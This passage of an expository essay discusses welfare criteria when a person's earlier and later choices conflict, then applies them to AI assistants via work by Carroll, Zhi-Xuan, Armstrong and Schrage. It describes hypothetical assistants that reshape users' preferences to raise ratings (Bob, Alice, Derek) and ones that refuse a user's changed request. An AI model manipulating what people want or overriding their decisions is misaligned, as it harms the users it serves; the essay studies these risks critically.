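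In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a disagreement about whether to trust a person's earlier or later choice when the two conflict. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is made at a distance from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which view is right.

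Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that never overrules a choice. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The time of choosing counts as an *ancillary condition*, which may affect what the person chooses but is not part of what they get. If a person chooses x over y at one time and y over x at another, the criterion does not rank either option above the other.

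The long-run criterion always favors the plan. In the β-δ model, it evaluates options as if β were 1. The table compares the two criteria for someone with a β of 0.5, when exercise lowers utility by 6 on the day.

| Benefit the next day | Choice the day before | Choice on the day | Bernheim and Rangel's criterion | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rest | Rest | Rest | Rest |
| 8 | Exercise | Rest | No verdict | Exercise |
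| 11 | Exercise | Rest | No verdict | Exercise |
| 13 | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise |

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no ranking when the benefit lies between 6 and 12, which is exactly when the person abandons a plan. With a β of 0.89, the average for work in the Berkeley study, it would give no ranking only between 6 and about 6.7. It would also rank seven sessions above none in the week of exercise, since the person prefers seven both the day before and on the first day.

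Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst exclude choices if there is good reason to distrust them. If we exclude choices made on the day, the two criteria agree in every row of the table, so the dispute becomes which choices to exclude. According to Infante and colleagues, the proposal treats a choice as suspect if the circumstances impair the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out the course of action they desire. An observer can check the first two without taking sides. But the dieter knows what a burger is and can read the menu, so only the third could make the choice suspect. To apply it, we would already have to know which desire was the dieter's own.

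### Assistants that hold people to plans or change what they want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict between a person and an AI assistant. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

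The assistant may also change what Alice wants. If developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but with habits that would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

Carroll and colleagues show how this can happen with Bob, who would rather not see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two and comes out ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change, and find problems with all of them. Applied to Alice, five of these are:

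| Objective | Whose view counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Alice when she gives the instruction | The assistant holds her to it after she has changed her mind for good |
| Real-time reward | Alice at each moment | The assistant makes her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Alice at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Privileged reward | The version of Alice that the designer considers correct | The designer picks the wrong version |
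| ParetoUD | Every version of Alice that could arise | The assistant may be unable to do anything |

A system that serves the reflective preference uses a privileged reward, a category in which Carroll and colleagues include work on correcting cognitive biases. They warn that such a system may still lead people away from the preference it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him to continue after he comes to dislike the life.

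ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the five. It lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the assistant did nothing. It has much the same weakness as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because when the versions disagree, doing nothing may be the only policy it allows. In Alice's case, the assistant might neither order the food nor remind her why she wanted to avoid it.

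Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant with a broad role should not aim to match preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with time and context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the assistant meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects agree on. They think learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

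Under this proposal, we still have to work out what a good assistant would do about Alice's order. It would presumably ask what had changed, and it would need to know what she wanted before and how much she cared about it. Menu comparisons and advance choices could help with that, even if the assistant didn't treat them as its goal.

Another approach is to ask Alice which of her preferences she wants to act on. In the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that a system should start from a person's revealed preferences and correct only what the person regards as a bias. If a dieter wishes cravings didn't influence their meals, the system should discount the cravings. If another person eats the same meals and likes being spontaneous, the system should make no correction.

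Armstrong lets people's preferences about their preferences overrule their ordinary preferences, and lets still higher levels overrule those. For example, many people would agree that the options they turn down shouldn't affect what they choose. But a guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and on reflection would want an exception for politeness. Noor and Takeoka's dieter also takes a smaller piece only when a larger one is available, so a system would have to ask whether the guest or the dieter was happy with the choice.

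This gives people some control over which self a system serves, but it doesn't show that the higher-level preference should take priority. Armstrong assumes that it should because he sees no clear way to weigh the levels against each other. His example is someone who wants to procrastinate less, but not if doing so would harm their imagination too much. The man with the strict weekly plan may sincerely wish he cared even less about pleasure. A system could also influence people's answers by choosing which questions to ask, so Armstrong suggests relying on data it could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year.

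### Learning a preference without enforcing it

These objections count more against enforcing a reflective preference than against learning it. An assistant that knows what Alice wanted earlier can remind her of it, suggest a healthier meal, or ask her to wait ten minutes, without refusing her order.

How confident the assistant needs to be depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Suppose that refusing the order makes Alice better off by 2 if she is having a lapse, but worse off by 5 if she has good reason to change her mind. A reminder that she can ignore helps less often, so it makes her better off by only 1 on average if she is having a lapse, but worse off by only 0.2 if she isn't. The reminder is better than doing nothing if the chance of a lapse is above 17%, but refusing is better than the reminder only if that chance is above 83%. The numbers are invented, but the assistant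 will need stronger evidence to refuse than to remind her whenever a mistaken refusal does much more harm than an unnecessary reminder.

Schrage proposes a response between obeying and refusing when a person's order conflicts with their earlier instruction. For example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any vendor renewal above 5%, then at 11pm orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the chief. For important decisions, it also asks what has changed: an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. The chief can still reverse the earlier decision. Schrage warns that an agent that holds people to the preferences they had at one time would stop them from becoming anyone they had not already committed to being.

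Asking people what has changed may help separate new knowledge from temptation. The woman in labour has a good answer, because she now knows how much it hurts, but a tired finance chief may not have one. Tempted people can also invent reasons, and Schrage reports no test of whether the question improves decisions.

Enforcement is easier to justify when the person has asked for it. Alice told her assistant to refuse, but an observer can only infer from a dieter's choice of restaurant that the dieter wants to avoid burgers. Even if the inference is correct, choosing a restaurant doesn't give anyone permission to cancel the dieter's order.

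Alice's instruction would be safer if it included a way to withdraw it, such as giving a day's notice. If she only has a craving, it will probably have passed by the next day, and the rule will have done what she wanted. If she has really changed her mind, she can cancel the rule and will lose only one evening. This also keeps some of the flexibility that people are reluctant to give up when they commit themselves. But a day's notice would be useless to the woman in labour, and her midwife should give her the pain relief when she asks for it.
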